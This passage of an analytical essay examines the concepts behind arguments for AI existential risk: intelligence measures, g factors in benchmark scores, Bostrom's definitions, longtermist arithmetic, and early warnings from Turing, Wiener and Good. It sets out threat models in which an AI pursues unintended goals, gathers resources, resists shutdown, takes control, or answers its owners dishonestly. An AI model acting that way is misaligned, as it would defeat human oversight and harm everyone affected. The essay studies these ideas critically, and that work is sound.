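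Bostrom used the estimates again in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how something smarter than present-day humans might arise. He gives selective breeding one paragraph and sets it aside because it would face political and moral obstacles and take generations. He gives embryo selection more space, but expects machines to go much further than improved humans could. Embryo selection matters to his forecast mainly because cleverer people might build AI sooner. The later chapters on what a superintelligent machine would do don't depend on these pages.

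Another passage in the book draws more on the habit of ranking minds. Bostrom adapts a diagram by Yudkowsky that places minds along a line, with the "village idiot" and Einstein close together and a superintelligence far beyond both. Ranking minds on a single line resembles IQ theory, but the diagram suggests that differences between people are too small to matter, which is nearly the opposite of what hereditarians think.

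### A formula for intelligence

The most exact definition in this literature comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter. As Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put it, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

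The agent π is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, such as a game of chess. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. A specialised machine that earns the full reward in one 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about one millionth. A modest learner that earns a tenth of the reward in a single 10-bit environment scores about a hundred times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter rank a very simple learning program above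 Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion.

Legg and Hutter took the wording of their definition from psychology. They collected definitions from Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, David Wechsler and others, and looked for common features. They also quoted the 1994 statement, sixteen years before the Microsoft researchers did, and called it a fairly mainstream view. They used intelligence tests to defend giving more weight to simplicity. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but testers mark that answer wrong.

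The mathematics came from the theory of computation. Kolmogorov complexity measures how far a computer could compress a description, and the exchange of actions and rewards is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Legg and Hutter say they derived their measure from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. They used the psychologists' definitions to help argue that what they had measured should be called intelligence.

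Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum of one agent's performance across environments, whereas a person's IQ is a position relative to other people and g is a pattern of correlations across a population. Their measure would still have a value if success in one environment were unrelated to success in another. Legg and Hutter also suspected that humans might not score very high on it compared with some learning algorithms.

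The formula's choice of weights is disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, as a justification for them. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that the scores depend heavily on which computer is used to measure program length, and that a contrived choice can put a useless agent near the top. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general. So the formula makes the idea of intelligence precise, but nobody can use it to find out whether a particular machine has overtaken people.

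### What the critics object to

The philosopher Stephen Cave argues in "The Problem with Intelligence" (2020) that people have used the idea of intelligence to justify ruling over others. Europeans defended colonial rule by claiming to be more intelligent, and psychologists used mental tests to decide whom the state should sterilise. In an earlier essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Cave suggested that people raised on this idea would naturally fear clever machines, since they assume that the cleverest are entitled to rule. This may well explain why the fear appeals to certain people, but a machine could take control of a power station without believing it was entitled to.

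Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which puts paid work ahead of everything else people do. Other definitions leave out physical tasks and so treat mental work as more important. *Unsocial Intelligence* does not regard such choices as errors, but calls for people to make them openly and democratically. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus about what researchers are trying to build.

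Gebru and Torres go further and argue that the search for AGI continues the work of the psychologists who ranked people by IQ. The Microsoft definition supports their case, and Legg and Hutter's reliance on psychologists supports it a little. But the case is not strong, because the argument about AI risk doesn't require a machine to have a high g or people to differ from one another in any particular way.

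In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score AI models, measure skill rather than intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his view, developers can raise a model's skill by training it on enough data without making it more intelligent. If he is right, rising scores make companies look closer to general intelligence than they are. Even so, a company could train a system to be very skilled at breaking into computers, and the harm would not depend on how the system acquired that skill.

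### The argument without a single scale

People who worry about AI can therefore reply that they can make their argument without the word "intelligence", as long as machines become good enough at particular tasks. Bostrom already defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is closer to a list of abilities than to a score. One can test this reply by restating the argument with such a list.

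1. Companies will build AI systems that are better than people at planning, persuading, earning money, breaking into computers and doing AI research.
2. One system, or several working together, will have all these abilities at the same time.
3. Some such system will pursue a goal that its designers did not intend.
4. It will serve that goal by gathering resources and preventing people from switching it off.
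5. People will be unable to stop it, and the loss will be permanent.

The claims about unintended goals, resources and shutdown change little if intelligence is several separate abilities rather than one general ability. A designer can still specify a goal badly, and money is still useful for pursuing it.

The claim that one system will surpass people at every ability is weaker if intelligence is a list of separate abilities rather than a single scale. On a single scale, a machine that rises far enough passes people at everything, so the claim needs little extra evidence, whereas a list requires evidence for each ability. Suppose each of five abilities has an 80% chance of exceeding human level by some date. If they always arrive together, the chance of having all five is 80%. If they are independent, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The true figure presumably lies in between, so assuming a single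 scale without saying so could more than double the estimate.

The same assumption supports the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea that machines would design better machines in a rapidly accelerating cycle. A system that improves at AI research becomes better at everything if intelligence is a single scale. But if abilities are separate, it might write excellent software and get no better at persuasion until someone gathers new data on persuasion. The claim that people could not intervene also loses some force, because a system that hacks brilliantly but plans badly would probably make visible mistakes that people might learn from.

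However, an AI system with uneven abilities could be dangerous long before it is general, and could pay people to do whatever it does badly. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems that are superhuman in some areas and far below humans in others "savant" AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up her criticism of the assumption that AI will move in a straight line from narrow tasks to human level and then beyond. People who judge a machine by its silliest errors may underestimate it. The argument for AI risk can do without IQ theory, but it then depends on how closely the abilities of AI systems in fact rise together.

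### Do AI models have a g factor?

Researchers have tried to answer that question by treating models like people and benchmarks like tests. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, its analysts ran a principal component analysis on an earlier version of the data. Krakauer collected published scores from 2019 to 2025. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used an older one for openly available models. Two other teams did factor analyses as part of larger projects, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity.

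| Source | What the researchers compared | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, on benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| Krakauer | 19 models on 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| Kearns | Open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks | 72% of the variance that the factors explain |
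| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models on 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models in 6 areas of creative work | 81.5% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the samples and methods differ and Epoch had to fill in many missing scores. But in each case one factor is much larger than the rest, and most of the percentages are above the human range. Epoch also found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category.

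Some of this comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but there were so few models that the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero.

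Kearns suspects that the general factor is partly a stand-in for model size, which predicts it moderately well. When he included size and also rescaled the scores so that they no longer bunched up near 0 and 100%, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same three factors, so the split seems to result mostly from the choice of scale, which makes it weaker evidence against a single ability.

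There is evidence that AI models' abilities are uneven, but it is weaker than it first appears. Epoch's second component separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at multi-step computer tasks and unusually poor at vision and advanced mathematics, from several of OpenAI's models, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance. Krakauer removed the general component from his five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But when five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, so their correlations must average about −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the pattern of correlations may still be meaningful, since mathematics and hard science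 questions remained correlated. His finding that the general factor has recently weakened rests on only four models in the latest period, and he says he cannot confirm it statistically.

Zhu's test is more useful because it measures how much a single score misses. He predicted each of four benchmarks of paid or practical work from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, so one number captures most of the difference between current models on these benchmarks. A three-factor summary explained 81%. Its advantage held with simple linear methods but reversed with more flexible ones, which fitted less well.

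Epoch's analysts point out that this could happen because one deep ability improves every skill, or because developers work on every skill at once to meet customer demand. The scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters for AI risk. If there is one deep ability, a company that trained a model to write software could find that it had also become good at deceiving people. If developers have to train each skill separately, dangerous abilities will mostly appear where someone trains for them. Companies train for some items on the list, including programming and AI research, but presumably have less reason to train for others.

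The analyses have limits even where they agree. Their benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and office work, so a strong factor among them is only indirect evidence about persuasion or long-term planning. They also compare models with other models, so if every model is equally bad at something that people find easy, they have no variation to detect. The index cannot show how far a model is above or below people in general. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

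The general factor in AI models also doesn't support hereditarian claims about people. Models have no genes and aren't a random sample from a population. Krakauer explains that developers design each one to improve on its predecessors, train them on overlapping text and tune them for known benchmarks. A general factor stronger than the human one can therefore arise from data, computing power and design. This doesn't prove that the human factor has similar causes, since different causes can produce the same pattern. But finding a strong factor doesn't show whether genes produced it, or why two groups have different averages. Differences in how OpenAI built and trained its models account for the whole gap between two of them in Krakauer's sample. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 14 out of 100 on the general factor, and o1-preview, released about eighteen months later, scores 100.

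## The value judgments inside the term existential risk

The argument about AI is that it could cause a permanent loss, and people disagree about what would be lost. The loss would be obvious if a machine killed everyone, but Bostrom's concept of existential risk also covers losses that leave billions of people alive and fairly comfortable.

### What Bostrom's definitions include

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Recognising curtailed potential, unlike annihilation, requires a view of what the potential is for, and Bostrom's categories show his. He called sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, perhaps because a religious or ecological movement takes over the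 world and stops technological progress. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

He asked whether a smooth transition to a posthuman world would count as a disaster if it took eighty years, since most people now alive would die before then. He thought it would if "desirable" meant desirable for people now alive, but left that question open.

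Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. His new classes were these:

| Class | What happens | Bostrom's view of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Descriptive |
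| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Descriptive |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that permanently wastes most of the possible value | Normative |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then ruins them for good | Normative |

Bostrom accepts that this makes existential risk partly an evaluative notion, but he seems to concede too little. In principle anyone could check whether a civilisation had reached technological maturity, but calling it a catastrophe if people never do is a value judgment. If people farmed, raised children and wrote music for the next million years with roughly today's technology, Bostrom would class this as permanent stagnation, which he considers comparable in seriousness to extinction. Torres seems right to complain in Truthdig that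 this picture ignores how Muslims, feminists, disabled people and others might imagine a good future.

Bostrom's best defence is that we may be badly confused about what is valuable. If so, we should want our descendants to have more knowledge, better cooperation and more powerful technology, so that they can recognise a good future and bring it about. This is a good reason to keep the choice open, but not to call it a catastrophe if people who have the choice keep declining it.

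The definition also fits AI awkwardly. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, whether or not it is human. Taken literally, this means humanity would not be extinct if a superintelligence killed every person, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent life from Earth. In 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In 2013 he illustrated flawed realisation with a world in which unconscious machines have replaced biological minds. So whether everyone's death counts as an existential catastrophe might depend on what the machines are like, though most people who fear AI would object to it regardless.

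The plain claim is that AI could cause every human being to die. Torres calls this the colloquial sense of existential risk and Bostrom's the canonical one. Torres had already separated the two in 2015 in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the IEET, a think tank that Bostrom co-founded. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, recommend the plain sense because most of the AI debate is about extinction anyway. The common compromise, "extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects", reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because people can still disagree about which prospects matter.

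### Why extinction might outweigh everything else

Some writers go further and claim that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses some of them. But he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should care much more about safety than speed. If a good future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses roughly a billionth of it, whereas extinction loses all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to slow AI down if doing so makes it safer.

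*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, gives the argument its best-known form. They defend an axiological claim, that effects on the far future matter most to how good an option is, and a deontic claim, that these effects also matter most to what we ought to do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper starts with the number of future people. If humanity lasts for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. Even if the chance of this is only 0.1%, the expected number is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion.

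One of their examples, quoted in the critical blog post *against longtermism*, applies this to AI. Suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that each dollar helps equally. A $10,000 donation is a hundred-thousandth of that money, so it would lower the probability by one in ten billion. Multiplying that by 10¹⁴ future lives gives 10,000 lives. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, saves about one life per $3,500, so $10,000 would save about three people there. On these figures, donating to AI safety would save about 3,500 times as many lives.

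The result reverses if the donor counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today. One ten-billionth of eight billion is 0.8 of a life, so the malaria nets are between three and four times better. Both calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in the value placed on unborn people.

Bostrom openly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference whether a person already exists or is "yet to be brought into existence". Many people reject the last assumption. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and someone who is never conceived has lost nothing. One difficulty with this view is that it seems to imply we do nothing wrong by leaving a ruined planet to people who would not have existed if we had behaved better. But it is a serious position, and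 its simplest version excludes most of the 10¹⁴ lives from the total.

Other objections concern the multiplication. Heikkinen examines moral views on which small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large harm to one, and argues that longtermists would do better to attack such views than to accommodate them. Torres points out that if someone says your next sneeze will blow up the universe, you can't be completely certain they are wrong, so a strict expected-value calculation may imply that you should never sneeze again. Many longtermists admit they have no good answer to cases like this.

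### Counting only people alive now

Taking the danger seriously doesn't require these value judgments. The main argument for this is in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people now alive for a tiny reduction in risk, which no democratic government could adopt as policy.

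Round figures for the United States show how this can be true. American agencies use a "value of a statistical life" of roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. It means, for example, that 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a risk expected to kill one of them. The country has about 340 million people, so a programme that lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a thousand would prevent 340,000 American deaths in expectation, worth about $4.4 trillion by the agencies' method. A $10 billion programme would be worth its price if it lowered the chance by about one in 440,000. The calculation leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born.

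The calculation has weaknesses. Agencies derive the $13 million from people's choices about small, familiar risks, such as dangerous jobs, and most people could not pay that sum to avoid certain death. Nobody can measure how much a programme reduces the chance of something that has never happened. Shulman is also not an outsider, since he used to work with Bostrom. But readers who dislike his associates can still check the arithmetic and replace any of the inputs.

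The figures also show why people who agree about the facts can disagree about what to do. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, the grants save a living person for about $12,500, which is extremely cheap by the standards of an American regulator but expensive for a donor who can give to any cause. The forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* argues that giving AI safety a high priority probably requires some concern for future people, contrary to the claim that AI safety has nothing to do with longtermism. That seems right for donors who can give to any cause, unless they think money lowers the risk considerably more than the example assumes.

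The value of future people matters most when the choice is between near-extinction and complete extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. If only present lives count, the difference between peace and the first war is far greater than the difference between the two wars, because the first war kills almost eight billion people and the second kills only about 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also end a history that had barely started. Yudkowsky seems to have relied on the same idea when someone asked on Twitter how many people may die to prevent AGI. As Torres reports in Truthdig, he replied that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, since humans could then still reach the stars one day. Most people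 who want to avoid extinction would be horrified by that answer, and a cost-benefit analysis that counts only present lives doesn't support it.

But one doesn't have to be a utilitarian to agree with Parfit. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, and mentions duties to pass on what our ancestors left us. Such views give a reason to care about human extinction without valuing each possible person separately, and they don't produce a number that outweighs every other concern.

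### Torres's own fear of extinction

Torres rejects longtermism and thinks it does not matter whether trillions of digital people ever exist. In 2023 they nevertheless wrote that people should of course care about the possibility of AGI killing everyone, since you, your family and your friends would all die. Torres doubted the risk on factual grounds. They had once found the arguments for it somewhat convincing, but changed their mind because nobody had described a plausible way for a machine to kill everyone.

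Torres now sounds more worried. In an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, published in May 2026, they say that any attempt to realise the TESCREAL vision will end in human extinction, and that even in the best case our species would be "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

Torres and Yudkowsky expect this for different reasons. Yudkowsky fears that the builders will lose control of the machine, whereas Torres thinks that the builders' success would also be fatal, because they want posthumans to replace us. Brennan disputes that such a replacement is always extinction, and says in the same article that Torres is free to believe that an upload with Brennan's memories and personality is "not Ozy". If everyone uploaded their minds willingly, Torres would presumably say that humanity had died out, and Brennan would say that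 it had survived in another form. They therefore disagree about what counts as extinction in some cases, though they would agree about a machine that simply killed everyone.

Torres's fear of extinction from AI shows that someone can have this fear without thinking that unborn people have any claim on us. But because Torres is a former longtermist, their fear is not independent evidence that the danger is real.

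### Whose safety, and at whose expense

*Whose Safety?* charges that the people who define "safety" decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. The paper draws on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argues that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. Under that assumption, harm to him counts as a catastrophe, while harm to Black people counts only as bias.

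Bostrom's early writing gives this some support. His 2002 grid classes genocide as a "local" terminal risk, one step below an existential one, and he notes in brackets that it had happened to several Indian nations. He also wrote that from the perspective of humankind the worst disasters so far, including the First World War and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". These judgments follow from measuring everything against the whole human future, a scale to which someone whose own people had nearly died out might reasonably object.

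To test the charge, *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. The paper concedes that this result follows partly from its definitions, which assigned most work on bias to AI ethics. It therefore also checked the papers' wording and found that only 3 of 254 papers about race described racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others showed that filters meant to remove toxic language harm speakers of African American English. It is odd to leave that out of safety research, since the filters are themselves a safety measure. Safety work can include such harms, as the safety frameworks of the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere do by covering discrimination.

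The charge is about how people use the term "existential risk" and choose their research topics. The claim that AI could cause human extinction can't leave Black people out, because it is about everybody. But critics also say that attention to extinction takes attention away from people AI is harming now, and that claim can be checked.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found longtermism in the background of some of the papers, and hardly any discussion of the chips, investment and politics that AI depends on. They argue that public attention is limited, so attention given to one possible future is taken away from other issues. This is plausible, but they do not measure this effect.

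Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises and find most of them unsupported. Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both. They also say that it draws lawmakers' attention to distant dangers, yet in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Because one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, their examples deserve more weight than their conclusion.

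*Whose Safety?*, a paper hostile to the safety movement, has the most useful figures. The share of accepted papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and the number focused on race from 17 to 69. If safety had displaced ethics, the ethics share should have fallen, though the figures can't rule out that ethics would have grown faster without the competition. But only 28 of the safety papers were about scheming, loss of control, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, so research on the catastrophes themselves was a very small part of the total.

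Research on public opinion supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments provide little evidence about how governments or foundations divide their money, which is where displacement would do the most damage.

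### Applying the values test

The claim that AI could kill everyone passes the test, because a person who welcomed the prospect could accept it on the same evidence as a person who dreaded it. Calling the prospect bad is a value judgment, but one that few people dispute. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* cites a few philosophers who doubt it, including David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm.

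Bostrom's definition of existential risk fails because it measures humanity's success by technological maturity, a particular ideal of development. This failure is less damaging than that of "higher race" and "lower race". Typologists had little left to say once they gave up the ranking, but the scenario in which a machine escapes control and kills everyone doesn't depend on that ideal.

The claim that preventing extinction should come first and the claim that present harms should come first both contain contested values. It is more helpful to apply Elizabeth Anderson's standard and check whether the values fix the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. They nearly do if the sum includes 10¹⁴ future lives. Malaria nets would then be the better choice only if the $1 billion of grants lowered the risk by less than one in 350 million, and nobody could detect a difference that small. If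 only living people count, the grants have to lower the risk by about one in 28,000 to match the nets. That is still very hard to estimate, but evidence about AI could change a donor's mind.

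## Turing, Wiener and Good: warnings from outside the transhumanist movement

Transhumanists did not invent the fear of AI, because Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all published versions of it between 1951 and 1965, before there was a transhumanist movement. Max More, who helped found that movement, was born in 1964. The texts by Turing, Wiener and Good are short, so it is fairly easy to see how much of the modern argument they contain.

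### Turing's debt to Samuel Butler

Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out in the 1930s what a general-purpose computer could do, gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he disputed the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience, taught by a schoolmaster who could press one key for pleasure and another for pain, much as reinforcement learning now uses numbers. Supposing such machines were possible, he said that they would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said we would have to expect them to take control at some stage.

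He did not explain why they would want to, but referred his listeners to *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel by Samuel Butler in which a nation has destroyed its advanced machines for fear that they would supplant people. Butler got the idea from Darwin. Taylor and Dorin recount that he read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated to New Zealand in 1859, and that in 1863 he published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper. He suggested that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day keep people as people keep horses and dogs. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, drew on the same book in developing eugenics. A critic could therefore trace both eugenics and the fear of AI to Darwin, but most of modern biology can be traced to him too.

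Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's talks from 1951. Turing said that even if we could keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, we would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He added that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Turing was talking about humiliation and loss of control, and did not say that the machines would kill anyone.

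### Wiener on the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and may become dangerous in doing so (Wiener, 1960). His main evidence was a checkers program that adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board according to which games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of practice, it could beat the man who wrote it.

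Wiener worried that a machine acting faster than people can follow may do what they asked for rather than what they wanted, and that they may not realise they need to turn it off until too late. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation from his son's employer after the son is killed at work. He also gave practical examples. A factory told to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell. A machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games could win on points while destroying the country, if the rules for winning differ from what the country wants. Wiener therefore argued that people should make sure the purpose they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

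This doesn't require a machine that is more intelligent than people in general, or one that wants to rule. Wiener also saw a conflict between intelligence and obedience. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both clever and subservient, and that nobody can be completely both. But he didn't explain how a machine might come to resist its owner, and in his account people lose control because they are slow.

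### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* four months later and called it a refutation. Today in Science History quotes its central passage: "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel said that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them under the programmer's rules.

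Samuel was right that the program had no will, but Wiener had not said that it did. The trouble is that a programmer may not foresee the subsidiary intentions that follow from his instructions. A programmer who asks for maximum output has in a sense also asked for a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles. Samuel could not have written down the weights that beat him either, although they followed from his instructions. His reply makes the programmer responsible for what the machine does, which seems fair, but it does not reduce the danger Wiener described.

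Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He still thought so two decades later, when a mathematician working on Wiener's papers asked him for comments. In his reply, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see his fears proved largely unjustified. Samuel's former employer, IBM, sold computers and had an interest in reassuring customers, but he had left the company by then, so his job can't fully explain his view.

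According to his comments, Wiener was relaxed about automation in 1952 because he thought machines would remain far simpler than brains and posed no danger beyond our own stupidity. By 1960, programs were beating their programmers and Wiener had changed his mind, which makes his warning more informative.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park. In a lecture at IBM in 1959, he said that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, credits this lecture with both the idea of an intelligence explosion and the need for goals friendly to humans.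 Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time.

Good (1966) gave the full version in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which people usually date to 1965. His argument takes up one paragraph. It can be set out like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
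2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and the improvements would not quickly become smaller or slower.
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

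Good did not state the fourth step, the feedback premise. He said that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The argument needs that step because a machine could be better than any human engineer and still be unable to improve much on its own design.

The condition in the last step is odd. Good assumed that people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it. A machine that was not docile could also answer, so its owners would need some other way to tell whether the answer was honest. People often leave out the condition when they repeat the argument. The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the sentence just before it. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity", kept it when he quoted Good in *Technological Singularity* (1993). The Extropians knew Vinge's work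 well, so on this point the influence ran from Good to the transhumanists.

Good began the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. The film-maker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good later changed his mind, writing in some biographical notes in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". Good thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines, and he compared us to lemmings.

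### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most thorough attack on the feedback premise. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours many times over. In one of Bostrom's models it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence. He gives four more reasons for doubt:

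- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it will run at most ten times faster.
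- Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only steady, linear gains in chess and Go ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

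Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers supported the premise by pointing out that Turing, who was somewhat cleverer than the average person, designed something enormously better than the average person could. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Bostrom argued that AI systems would become easier to improve as they became more powerful. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Thorstad thinks the record of the past fifty years suggests the opposite.

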